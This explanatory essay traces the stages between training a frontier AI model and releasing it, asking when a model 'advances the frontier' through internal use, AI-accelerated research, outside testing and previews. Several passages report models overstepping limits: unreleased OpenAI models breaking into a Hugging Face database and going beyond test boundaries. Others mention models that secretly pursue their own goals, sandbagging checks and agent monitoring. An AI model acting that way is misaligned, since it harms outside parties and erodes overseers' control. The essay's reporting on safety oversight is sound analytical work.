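# At which stage a frontier AI model advances the frontier, from internal use to public release

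## What stages lie between training a model and releasing it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rarely start selling one right after training it. For weeks or months before the public can sign up, the developer's staff use the model, outside specialists test it for dangers, and a few chosen customers try it. This period became more important in 2026, when several developers offered their strongest models to small groups instead of putting them on general sale.

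Whether a developer has kept a promise not to advance the frontier depends on which stage one looks at, and on what "advancing the frontier" means, since people use the phrase for at least three different things. Suppose a developer makes this promise and then gives its strongest model to fifty companies but not to the public. The developer could say it kept the promise because the public cannot buy the model. A critic could answer that the developer broke the promise months earlier, when training finished, and that giving the model to the fifty companies only made the breach visible. This example is hypothetical, but Anthropic made early promises about not advancing the frontier, and in 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations a model that the public could not use.

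### The stages in order

Training leaves behind checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at successive points. A late checkpoint already works as a model, in the sense that somebody can load it and put questions to it. What makes up the model is its weights, the numbers that training has set, and whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer. Most outsiders never get them. They reach the model through the developer's servers, behind safeguards: training, filters and monitoring that stop the model from serving some requests. Safeguards let a developer offer one model at several levels of capability. The usual order of stages is this:

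| Stage | Who has access | What they may do with the model | Do they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and checkpoints | The research team and its automated tests | Train it further, measure it, compare saved versions | No |
| Internal use | The developer's staff and systems, sometimes only certain teams | Real work, such as writing code and running experiments | No; the developer bears the computing cost |
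| Outside testers | Red teamers (specialists who attack a system to find its flaws), evaluation groups, academics | Examine it and report what they find | No; the developer may pay them |
| Government testers | Government agencies and state institutes | Examine it, mostly for threats to security | No |
| Limited preview | Customers whom the developer has chosen | Real work, on terms the developer sets | Varies; some get free use |
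| Trusted access | Users whom the developer has vetted under a standing scheme | Real work with capabilities that the public version refuses | Usually, like other customers |
| General availability | Anyone who accepts the terms | Whatever the terms and safeguards allow | Free up to a limit, or paid |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who can fetch the files and run them | Run it, alter it and retrain it, out of the developer's sight | Usually nothing for the files; the hardware costs money |

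The rows simplify what happens in practice. For example, "outside tester" covers people with very different levels of access to a model. The specialists who examined OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 could mostly just use early versions and report back. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors who may get checkpoints, source code and training data, according to a company statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, Apollo Research, planned to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Little besides their employer makes those six outsiders, but Mowshowitz still complains that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September.

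Government testers often evaluate a model alongside private ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI planned to ask both government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the cybersecurity abilities of its model Astra before deploying it. Government testers have a separate row because a state that learns what a model can do may act on that knowledge in ways that a research group cannot.

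The stages also overlap. Staff keep using a model after its launch, and testers may still be working when customers get access. A developer can skip stages, as OpenAI did when it went from sharing GPT-2 with research partners to releasing its weights for download, without first offering it to vetted customers. A model can also stay at one stage permanently or for a long time; OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026. A model can even return to an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused staff access after they saw kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had missed.

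### Two scales, each coarse where the other is fine

Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the options into six levels of access. Solaiman works on policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, and she drew the levels from systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022:

- **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can reach any part of the system, and at the extreme only a select group inside knows that it exists. Her examples are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher.
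- **Gradual or staged release.** The developer lets the system out in steps and uses the time between them to study possible harms.
- **Hosted access.** The developer runs the model on its own servers and people type into a simple interface, as with ChatGPT.
- **Cloud or API access.** Other people's software can call the model through a programming interface (API). Sometimes the developer also lets them fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own data.
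- **Downloadable.** The weights go out, while the developer keeps back other parts such as the training data.
- **Fully open.** Everything goes out, training data and code included. BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built together, is one of her cases.

Staged release is the only item on this list that describes a timetable instead of an amount of access. Solaiman adds that a developer who offers hosted, API or downloadable access can open it to the public or gate it by choosing who gets in. In her terms, limited previews and trusted-access programs are both gated access, and neither has its own level on the scale. Gating can fail when users share passwords or screens, or when a model's weights leak, as those of the image generator Stable Diffusion did 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

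The scale measures openness, or how much of a system outsiders can access. That suits Solaiman's question of how to weigh the concentration of power in a few companies against the risk of misuse. But the scale does little to distinguish the steps before a developer offers an interface. A half-trained checkpoint and a finished model that writes code for a thousand employees are both "fully closed", although a promise about the frontier would mostly have to settle how to treat the difference between them. It also fits outside testing badly, because a model that fifty red teamers can query is no longer closed by her definition, yet nobody would call it released.

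Solaiman's later paper with Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release* (2025), distinguishes availability (whether a developer has let people have a component) from accessibility (whether those people can use it in practice). Accessibility depends on resourcing (hardware and cost), technical usability (interfaces and tools) and utility (for instance, whether the model handles the user's language). Anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it at reduced numerical precision took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Users of a closed model with a chat window need no such hardware. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk on the paper, Solaiman (2025) cited the man who blew up a Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel after using ChatGPT to help plan it. She emphasised how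 easily a non-technical person could use ChatGPT and put little weight on the model itself. The table's column on who has access records only availability, so a cheap model and an expensive one in the same row can reach very different numbers of people.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the path differently, into three stages, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. In research, the company trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. In internal deployment, "OpenAI employees use models for practical work". In external deployment, models become available to people and organisations more broadly. Researchers can therefore already use a model before internal deployment begins, but only then does the work become practical and leave the sandbox. Staff may then connect the model to the wider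 internet, the office chat system, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to a Chinese news summary, ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Solaiman treats the time before release as one level and divides the time after it into several. OpenAI's three stages split up the time before release but treat everything after it as a single stage, so the fifty companies and the general public fall in the same one. Neither scale has an obvious place for outside testers. The assessors who study OpenAI's training checkpoints, for example, are strictly outsiders in the research stage. Anyone drafting a rule of restraint would have to adapt either scale before using it.

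### GPT-2 and GPT-4

Developers were splitting release into steps well before 2026. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but declined to release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications" (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Instead it released a much smaller version with 124 million parameters (roughly, the model's weights). Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release*, 2019).

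In a follow-up post in August 2019, OpenAI named four research partners that were analysing the full model before its release: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Their research questions included whether readers believed the model's text and whether extremists could use it for propaganda. In the same post, OpenAI also said it had talked with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November, other organisations had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule mainly to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

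The stages were less orderly for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the model finished training in August 2022 and the company began recruiting outside experts to attack it that same month. More than 50 took part. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The center had access to several early versions but could not fine-tune them, and it never got the final version, which was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after training ended.

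The public had been using GPT-4 for weeks before OpenAI announced it. Early in February, Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chat function, as a limited preview with a waiting list. In its launch post, Microsoft said that Bing ran on a "next-generation OpenAI large language model" more powerful than ChatGPT, but did not name the model. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft confirmed that it was GPT-4, customised for search, and that anyone who had tried the preview in the last five weeks had used an early version; Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023) and Fortune (2023) both quote the statement. OpenAI's report dates its internal adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March, about a month after the public began chatting with an earlier version through Bing. Dating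 GPT-4's release by its announcement therefore puts it at least five weeks too late, and the announcement does not mention the earlier use.

### What "advancing the frontier" can mean

The two histories are enough to pull the phrase apart.

Advancing the frontier can mean raising the best capability that exists anywhere. GPT-4 probably did this in August 2022, when nobody outside OpenAI could use it, though another company might have had a better unreleased model. Outsiders cannot check whether a model advances the frontier in this sense, and sometimes the developer cannot either.

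Advancing the frontier can mean raising the best capability that outsiders can use. By this definition, GPT-4 advanced it in February 2023 with the Bing preview, if the model was stronger than ChatGPT, as Microsoft claimed, and no other company offered anything better. The date also depends on which outsiders count, because the preview had a waiting list and people who had been admitted could use a better model than those still waiting.

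Advancing the frontier can also mean speeding up other developers. For example, several groups rebuilt GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full version. They apparently needed only a paper describing the method and evidence that it worked. It is harder to say how much time this saved them, since some of them may already have been working toward similar models. OpenAI conceded in November 2019 that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release".

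If the developer with fifty customers had the best model in the world, it raised the best capability that exists as soon as training got far enough, regardless of who could use the model. Giving those customers access raised the best capability that outsiders can use, but only for the fifty of them. Whether the developer also sped up rivals depends on facts the example doesn't include, such as whether any of the customers build AI models and what the developer published about its methods. The developer may not have broken its promise at all, because the promise was about the frontier, and a company's strongest model may still be weaker than what a competitor already sells.

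### Advancing the frontier is not the same as causing danger

A model can advance the frontier without being dangerous, or be dangerous without advancing it. The two are easy to confuse because people who want developers to hold back usually worry about harm.

The final GPT-2 release advanced the frontier little or not at all, since larger models were already out, but it still carried some risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. The risk was modest, since OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse by then, and it did not come from advancing the frontier. The same would be true of the risk from any lagging model that someone publishes without safeguards.

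GPT-4 was a clear step up in general ability, but testers found its dangerous skills limited in several areas. It was no better than existing tools at exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the versions the Alignment Research Center tested failed to replicate themselves. These findings are only partly reassuring, because the same report says that an early version gave fuller guidance on planning attacks before OpenAI added safeguards.

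A model can also cause harm before its release. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models that the company was testing internally broke into a database at Hugging Face. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared this to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground. The break-in harmed an outside company without changing the best capability that outsiders could use.

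OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level of dangerous capability, and during development for models at the "Critical" level, "irrespective of deployment plans". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

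Some people count speed itself as a danger. The GPT-4 report lists "acceleration" among the risks that OpenAI explored, alongside privacy and cybersecurity. On that view, every advance is a little dangerous because it leaves everyone less time to prepare. Even so, a rule against danger differs from a promise about the frontier because the rule lets a developer build as capable a model as it likes, provided that the safeguards keep up. The developer with fifty customers could therefore follow its safety policy fully and still have broken its promise.

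## Does a model advance the frontier while only its developer uses it?

A model stronger than every other raises the best capability that exists even if nobody uses it. Using it internally can advance the frontier again by helping the developer build a still stronger successor sooner, since much of the work staff do with the model goes into building the next one. The size of this effect depends on how much the model helps, and Anthropic in particular published numbers on this during 2026.

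### How a model helps build its successor

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses its own model Claude, divides the work of making a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, running infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. Anthropic's staff now hand large parts of both to agents, models that can run programs and work through long tasks without a person at each step.

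A person typically gives an agent a goal, such as making a program run faster. The agent writes the code, times it and tries again. An automated reviewer, also Claude, checks the change for bugs and security flaws before it goes into the company's shared codebase. The agent can then run an experiment with the new code, read the results and suggest a next step, while a person decides which direction to pursue. Some of this code trains the next model. If that code runs faster, the same chips do more training in a week, so the developer either finishes the next model sooner or makes it better.

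A lot of the help is maintenance. An ordinary software update once caused tens of thousands of training jobs to fail, and an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this work would have taken people two to three days.

Agents have also done something closer to research. In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving a group of them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people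 had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

The slow steps then limit the whole process. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck once agents produced more code than people could read, and that staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. If code review doesn't get faster, writing code ten times faster speeds up the whole process by much less than ten times.

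In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe why a company might keep its best models internal. They work mainly at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and they define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They argue that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do part of their work helps the leading company get further ahead. They call this a "winner takes all" dynamic. The leading company then has a reason to sell less of its best work, since keeping the model internal protects its advantage. Some models might never be released.

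Stix and colleagues therefore see internal use as a source of both benefit and risk, whatever happens at release. A model inside the company may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successor, and about a company gathering great power without anyone outside noticing. Models under internal test did reach outside systems in 2026, but those incidents concern risk and did not advance the frontier. The forecast that companies would withhold models to gain an advantage is harder to check, because a company doing so could always say it was acting for safety.

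### What Anthropic has measured

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent in preview. The figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other software instead of people. But the share of lines is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. An engineer who has already designed a program and lets Claude type it out saves some time, but far less than 80%.

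Output per engineer is a more direct measure of speed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in July that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

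In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it had a low opinion of such surveys because people find it hard to give calibrated answers about their own productivity. It asked for a bigger sample and more finely graded answers. METR also objected to the company's wider argument because it overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal well before fully automating it.

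In a more controlled test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure, but it covers only research in which someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the answer.

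Anthropic also tried to test judgement. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Choosing moments when the human had gone wrong favoured the models. On 127 other moments when the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

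The broadest measure is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published in September 2026. It rates each kind of research task on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, "collaborates", the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, though none had reached AL5.

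ITHome's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into a tree of 542 headings, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Because Claude was rating its own work, the grading may have been lenient. Leniency alone probably can't explain a rise from 1% to 26% in six months in the share of work Claude leads, but the exact figure is less reliable than the direction. Even if Claude leads a quarter of the work, the next model won't arrive sooner if the other three quarters determine how long development takes.

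### How much sooner the next model arrives

For most of 2026, people still disagreed about whether all this makes models improve faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, summarises a July 2025 workshop where some experts considered AI-assisted research a possible source of major strategic surprise, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concluded in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. Mythos Preview looked like a jump, but it was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might have produced it.

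Anthropic's own position in September was cautious. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on abilities and risks that accompanied the model, the company found no sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI. The same card did put the overall speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor.)

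A stronger claim is that AI research has begun to accelerate by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what that would take. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI then helps to find better algorithms. The loop speeds up on its own, without extra staff or chips, when the product of three quantities exceeds one:

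*return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1*

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. The first gives the growth in algorithmic efficiency that extra research effort produces. The second gives the extra research effort that comes from better AI, and the third the gain in capability from better algorithms. (A fourth term, in the authors' best guess, is close to zero.)

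The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. On existing data, the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the estimated gain has been about 9% per point.

The threshold can be roughly reconstructed by assuming that algorithmic efficiency rises in proportion to research effort. Epoch's data suggest that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, those 6.5 points make it roughly 2.5 times as productive, which is about enough to produce another improvement of the same size. At 9% per point, research becomes less than twice as productive, so each round brings a smaller gain than the one before.

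The 9% is a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. They also note that a shortage of human judgement, chips or data could weaken the loop later. But even if they are right that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, a model in internal use can still advance the frontier. Developers keep adding staff and chips, and a 9% gain per point on top of that growth makes the next model arrive sooner. The paper is evidence against a runaway acceleration, but a promise not to advance the frontier also covers much less dramatic progress.

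The best evidence on the actual pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which reports on eleven weeks of work at the company. METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, and interviewed about fifteen staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate on the company's version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

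This does not flatly contradict the September system card. If progress now runs at 1.9 or 2 times the old rate and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 or 1.8 times, a little short of double. The uncertainty in those numbers is much larger than the gap between them. METR said it would not be surprised by a true overall figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to METR, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

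METR also conceded that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. It gave almost no weight to informal Slack polls in which employees claimed to work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's figure was higher than the speed-up of 1.7 given a few weeks earlier in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz argues that somebody looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. If so, the gap between the best existing capability and the best capability available to outsiders was growing, and outsiders could not have measured it without being given access.

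### How long a model stays inside, and what outsiders learn

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Its example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave access only to selected organisations. For GPT-4, about six months passed between the end of training and the Bing preview.

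METR found newer cases at Anthropic, three unreleased models that it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October, so Model 2 had been finished for more than three months by the time of METR's report. The Indian Express links the three models to the acceleration and to the productivity gains that staff reported. METR also counted a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

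If a developer makes two years' progress in one year, three months of internal use correspond to about six months of progress at the old rate. The same delay before release therefore hides more progress than it used to.

Developers disclose fairly little about periods of internal use. In September, Anthropic disclosed more than developers usually do. It reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time, and that an automatic monitor checked each action before it went ahead and blocked about one in 47,000. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power used for AI research went to safety work. An outsider cannot tell from these figures which model the agents were running or how much better it was than the one on sale.

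*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies report what their internal models can do, how they use them, what safety measures apply and who is responsible. Maheshwari and colleagues want a risk report whenever a developer begins internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model, partly because laws in California, New York and the European Union now address internal use. Data on how much developers spend on running AI for their own research would reveal more about the frontier, but Cunningham and colleagues looked for it and wrote "no data available".

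Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing what drives the speed-up might give others a roadmap. He acknowledged that this explanation also suits the company commercially. If he is right, though, publishing a full report on internal use would itself advance the frontier, in the sense of speeding up other developers. Confidential reports to a regulator or an outside evaluator would avoid most of this problem, but the public would have to take somebody's word for the findings.

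### Published results from an unreleased model

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, along with the post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many had proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such a formal proof could contain errors.

Mathematicians could now use the model's work, but nobody outside the developer could give the model a new problem or ask it to repair a faulty proof. If capability means being able to do something new, the manuscripts did not improve the best capability available to outsiders. They did advance mathematics, to the extent that the proofs hold up, but promises about the AI frontier do not normally cover advances in mathematics.

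OpenAI chose which results to publish, so it seems fair to call this internal use with public results. The case would look more like release if OpenAI had invited mathematicians to send in problems, run the model on them, and returned the answers a week later. The mathematicians would then have received most of what customers want from a model without using it themselves. A rule that refers only to "access" would treat both cases as internal use and miss the second one's similarity to release.

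The manuscripts may also encourage other developers to build similar models, as GPT-2 encouraged imitators, because they are evidence that a model can do this kind of mathematics. A rival could also train on the proofs, although 722 documents are very little training data and don't directly reveal how OpenAI built the model. It is unknown how much the manuscripts have sped up anyone's work.

### A shelved model that stays in use

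OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. OpenAI is reportedly keeping the base model for further training. A base model is the result of the first and most expensive phase of training, before the developer trains it to behave as a product.

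This decision was costly, and it kept the best capability available to outsiders lower than it would otherwise have been. It did not lower the best capability in existence, since OpenAI did not delete anything. If the fault lies in the later training, OpenAI can repeat that phase on the same base and offer the result under another name. The public would then get a similar or better model some months late.

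Shelving the model would fully satisfy a promise "not to release models beyond the frontier" but not a promise "not to build" them, since the company had already built it. Whether shelving satisfied a promise not to *use* such a model would depend on whether staff still run it and whether further training counts as use. Further training probably should count, because retraining the base is one of the most direct ways an unreleased model can contribute to its successor.

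### Whether the gain stays with the developer

A developer might accept all this but argue that internal use advances only its own frontier, because competitors cannot use the model to improve theirs.

The reply holds for a company in second place until it overtakes the leader. If that company doubles its pace by using its own models, it narrows the gap without raising the best capability that exists. The reply fails for the leader, because any advance beyond its own best model also advances the frontier. Companies may not know which of them leads, since each sees its own unreleased models but only the released models of the others. A developer could therefore sincerely believe it was catching up while it was advancing the frontier.

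The reply is stronger when the question is whether internal use speeds up other developers, and companies take steps to prevent that. Anthropic's redactions are one example, and its public model Claude Fable 5 is another. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reports that Fable 5 is identical to the restricted Claude Mythos 5, except that it refuses some kinds of request and gives deliberately worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. A competitor who buys access to Fable 5 therefore gets the coding help but less of the research help available to Anthropic's staff.

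These barriers hold back the tool and the method, but not the successor that the developer built sooner by using the tool. The developer will normally want to sell that successor. Once it does, customers get a stronger product earlier, and competitors have to respond. The gain stays with the developer only if it also keeps the successor internal, as Stix and colleagues feared. The company can then keep widening a lead that nobody outside can see.

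## What changes when outside testers get access?

During internal use, only the developer's staff can work with a new model. When the first outside tester logs in, the best capability that outsiders can use has, on a literal reading, gone up. Few people would call that a release, because testers get the model to examine it and normally may not use it for anything else. But some testers see more of a model than any paying customer will, and what they learn could reach a rival.

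### From a chat window to a desk at the developer

Testers' access ranges from a few typed conversations to weeks among the developer's own researchers. The more access they have, the more could leave the developer:

| Access | What a tester can do with it | What could leave the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Ask questions by hand | Knowledge that the model exists and roughly how good it is; a few outputs |
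| Programming interface, safeguards on | Run thousands of automatic tests | Precise scores; outputs in bulk |
| Programming interface, safeguards off | Measure abilities that the public version hides | Dangerous outputs, and sometimes the model's raw reasoning |
| Several checkpoints | Compare versions from different points in training | Signs of how fast the model improved, and perhaps why |
| Staff-level access | Read code and training data, question researchers | The developer's methods |

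The last column doesn't list the weights because testers normally use a model on the developer's servers. None of the published terms described below allows a tester to take away a copy of the model.

The number of testers matters as well as their level of access. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it worked with more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). For several months, they had snapshots of the model at different stages of training and safeguard development. The developer in the earlier example had only fifty customers, so we can't tell whether a release is a test or a preview by counting the people with access.

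According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company by default gives assessors models that are "intended to be public or production-ready". A tester can give such a model thousands of tasks through a programming interface and keep all the answers. A rival that obtained those answers could use them for distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability. Most safety tests would be a poor source for this, but METR's are better because they include long software tasks, and a rival might well want worked solutions to those.

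To find out how much harm a model could do, testers need a version without safeguards. For GPT-5, OpenAI let specialists in cybersecurity and biology test versions with and without safeguards. Several groups could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming. METR (2026) got both kinds of access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, along with a guide to the software that runs the model as an agent. A model's raw reasoning is probably more useful than its answers to anyone trying to copy it, because the reasoning includes the intermediate steps.

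Tests without safeguards can also go wrong more directly. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of the test. Like the Hugging Face break-in, these were safety failures and did not advance the frontier.

Some testers get several checkpoints of a model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. A tester who compares checkpoints can see how quickly the model improved. A tester who also knows what the developer changed between them can see which changes worked, and that knowledge would help a rival more than a single score would. But early access does not always lead to a published finding. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the group's evaluations, includes a checkpoint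 of Claude Opus 4.6 for which Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

The closest access so far came in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The article adds that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Keeping the devices on site only partly addresses that worry, because researchers can remember ideas from the code they read.

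### What testers sign, and how long they stay

Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its own. Under those terms, an unreleased model's outputs are confidential, and so is any work the tester produces with the model. Testers may use confidential information only for their work for OpenAI. They may publish research if it has no commercial purpose and OpenAI approves the text first. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

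The excerpts define a non-public model as one that OpenAI has not released "to the general public". A model in limited preview would therefore still be non-public, and a tester would need written permission to publish results about it, even if fifty companies were already using it.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. This right of approval keeps OpenAI's methods from rivals, but OpenAI could also use it to suppress bad news. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

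METR had more freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, for an assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March. None of the four could veto the public report, but each could redact its own non-public information or withdraw without METR telling anyone. METR published the report on 19 May, about two months after the assessment ended. It also tested an early Claude Mythos Preview in March and published the result in May. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, tested that model too.

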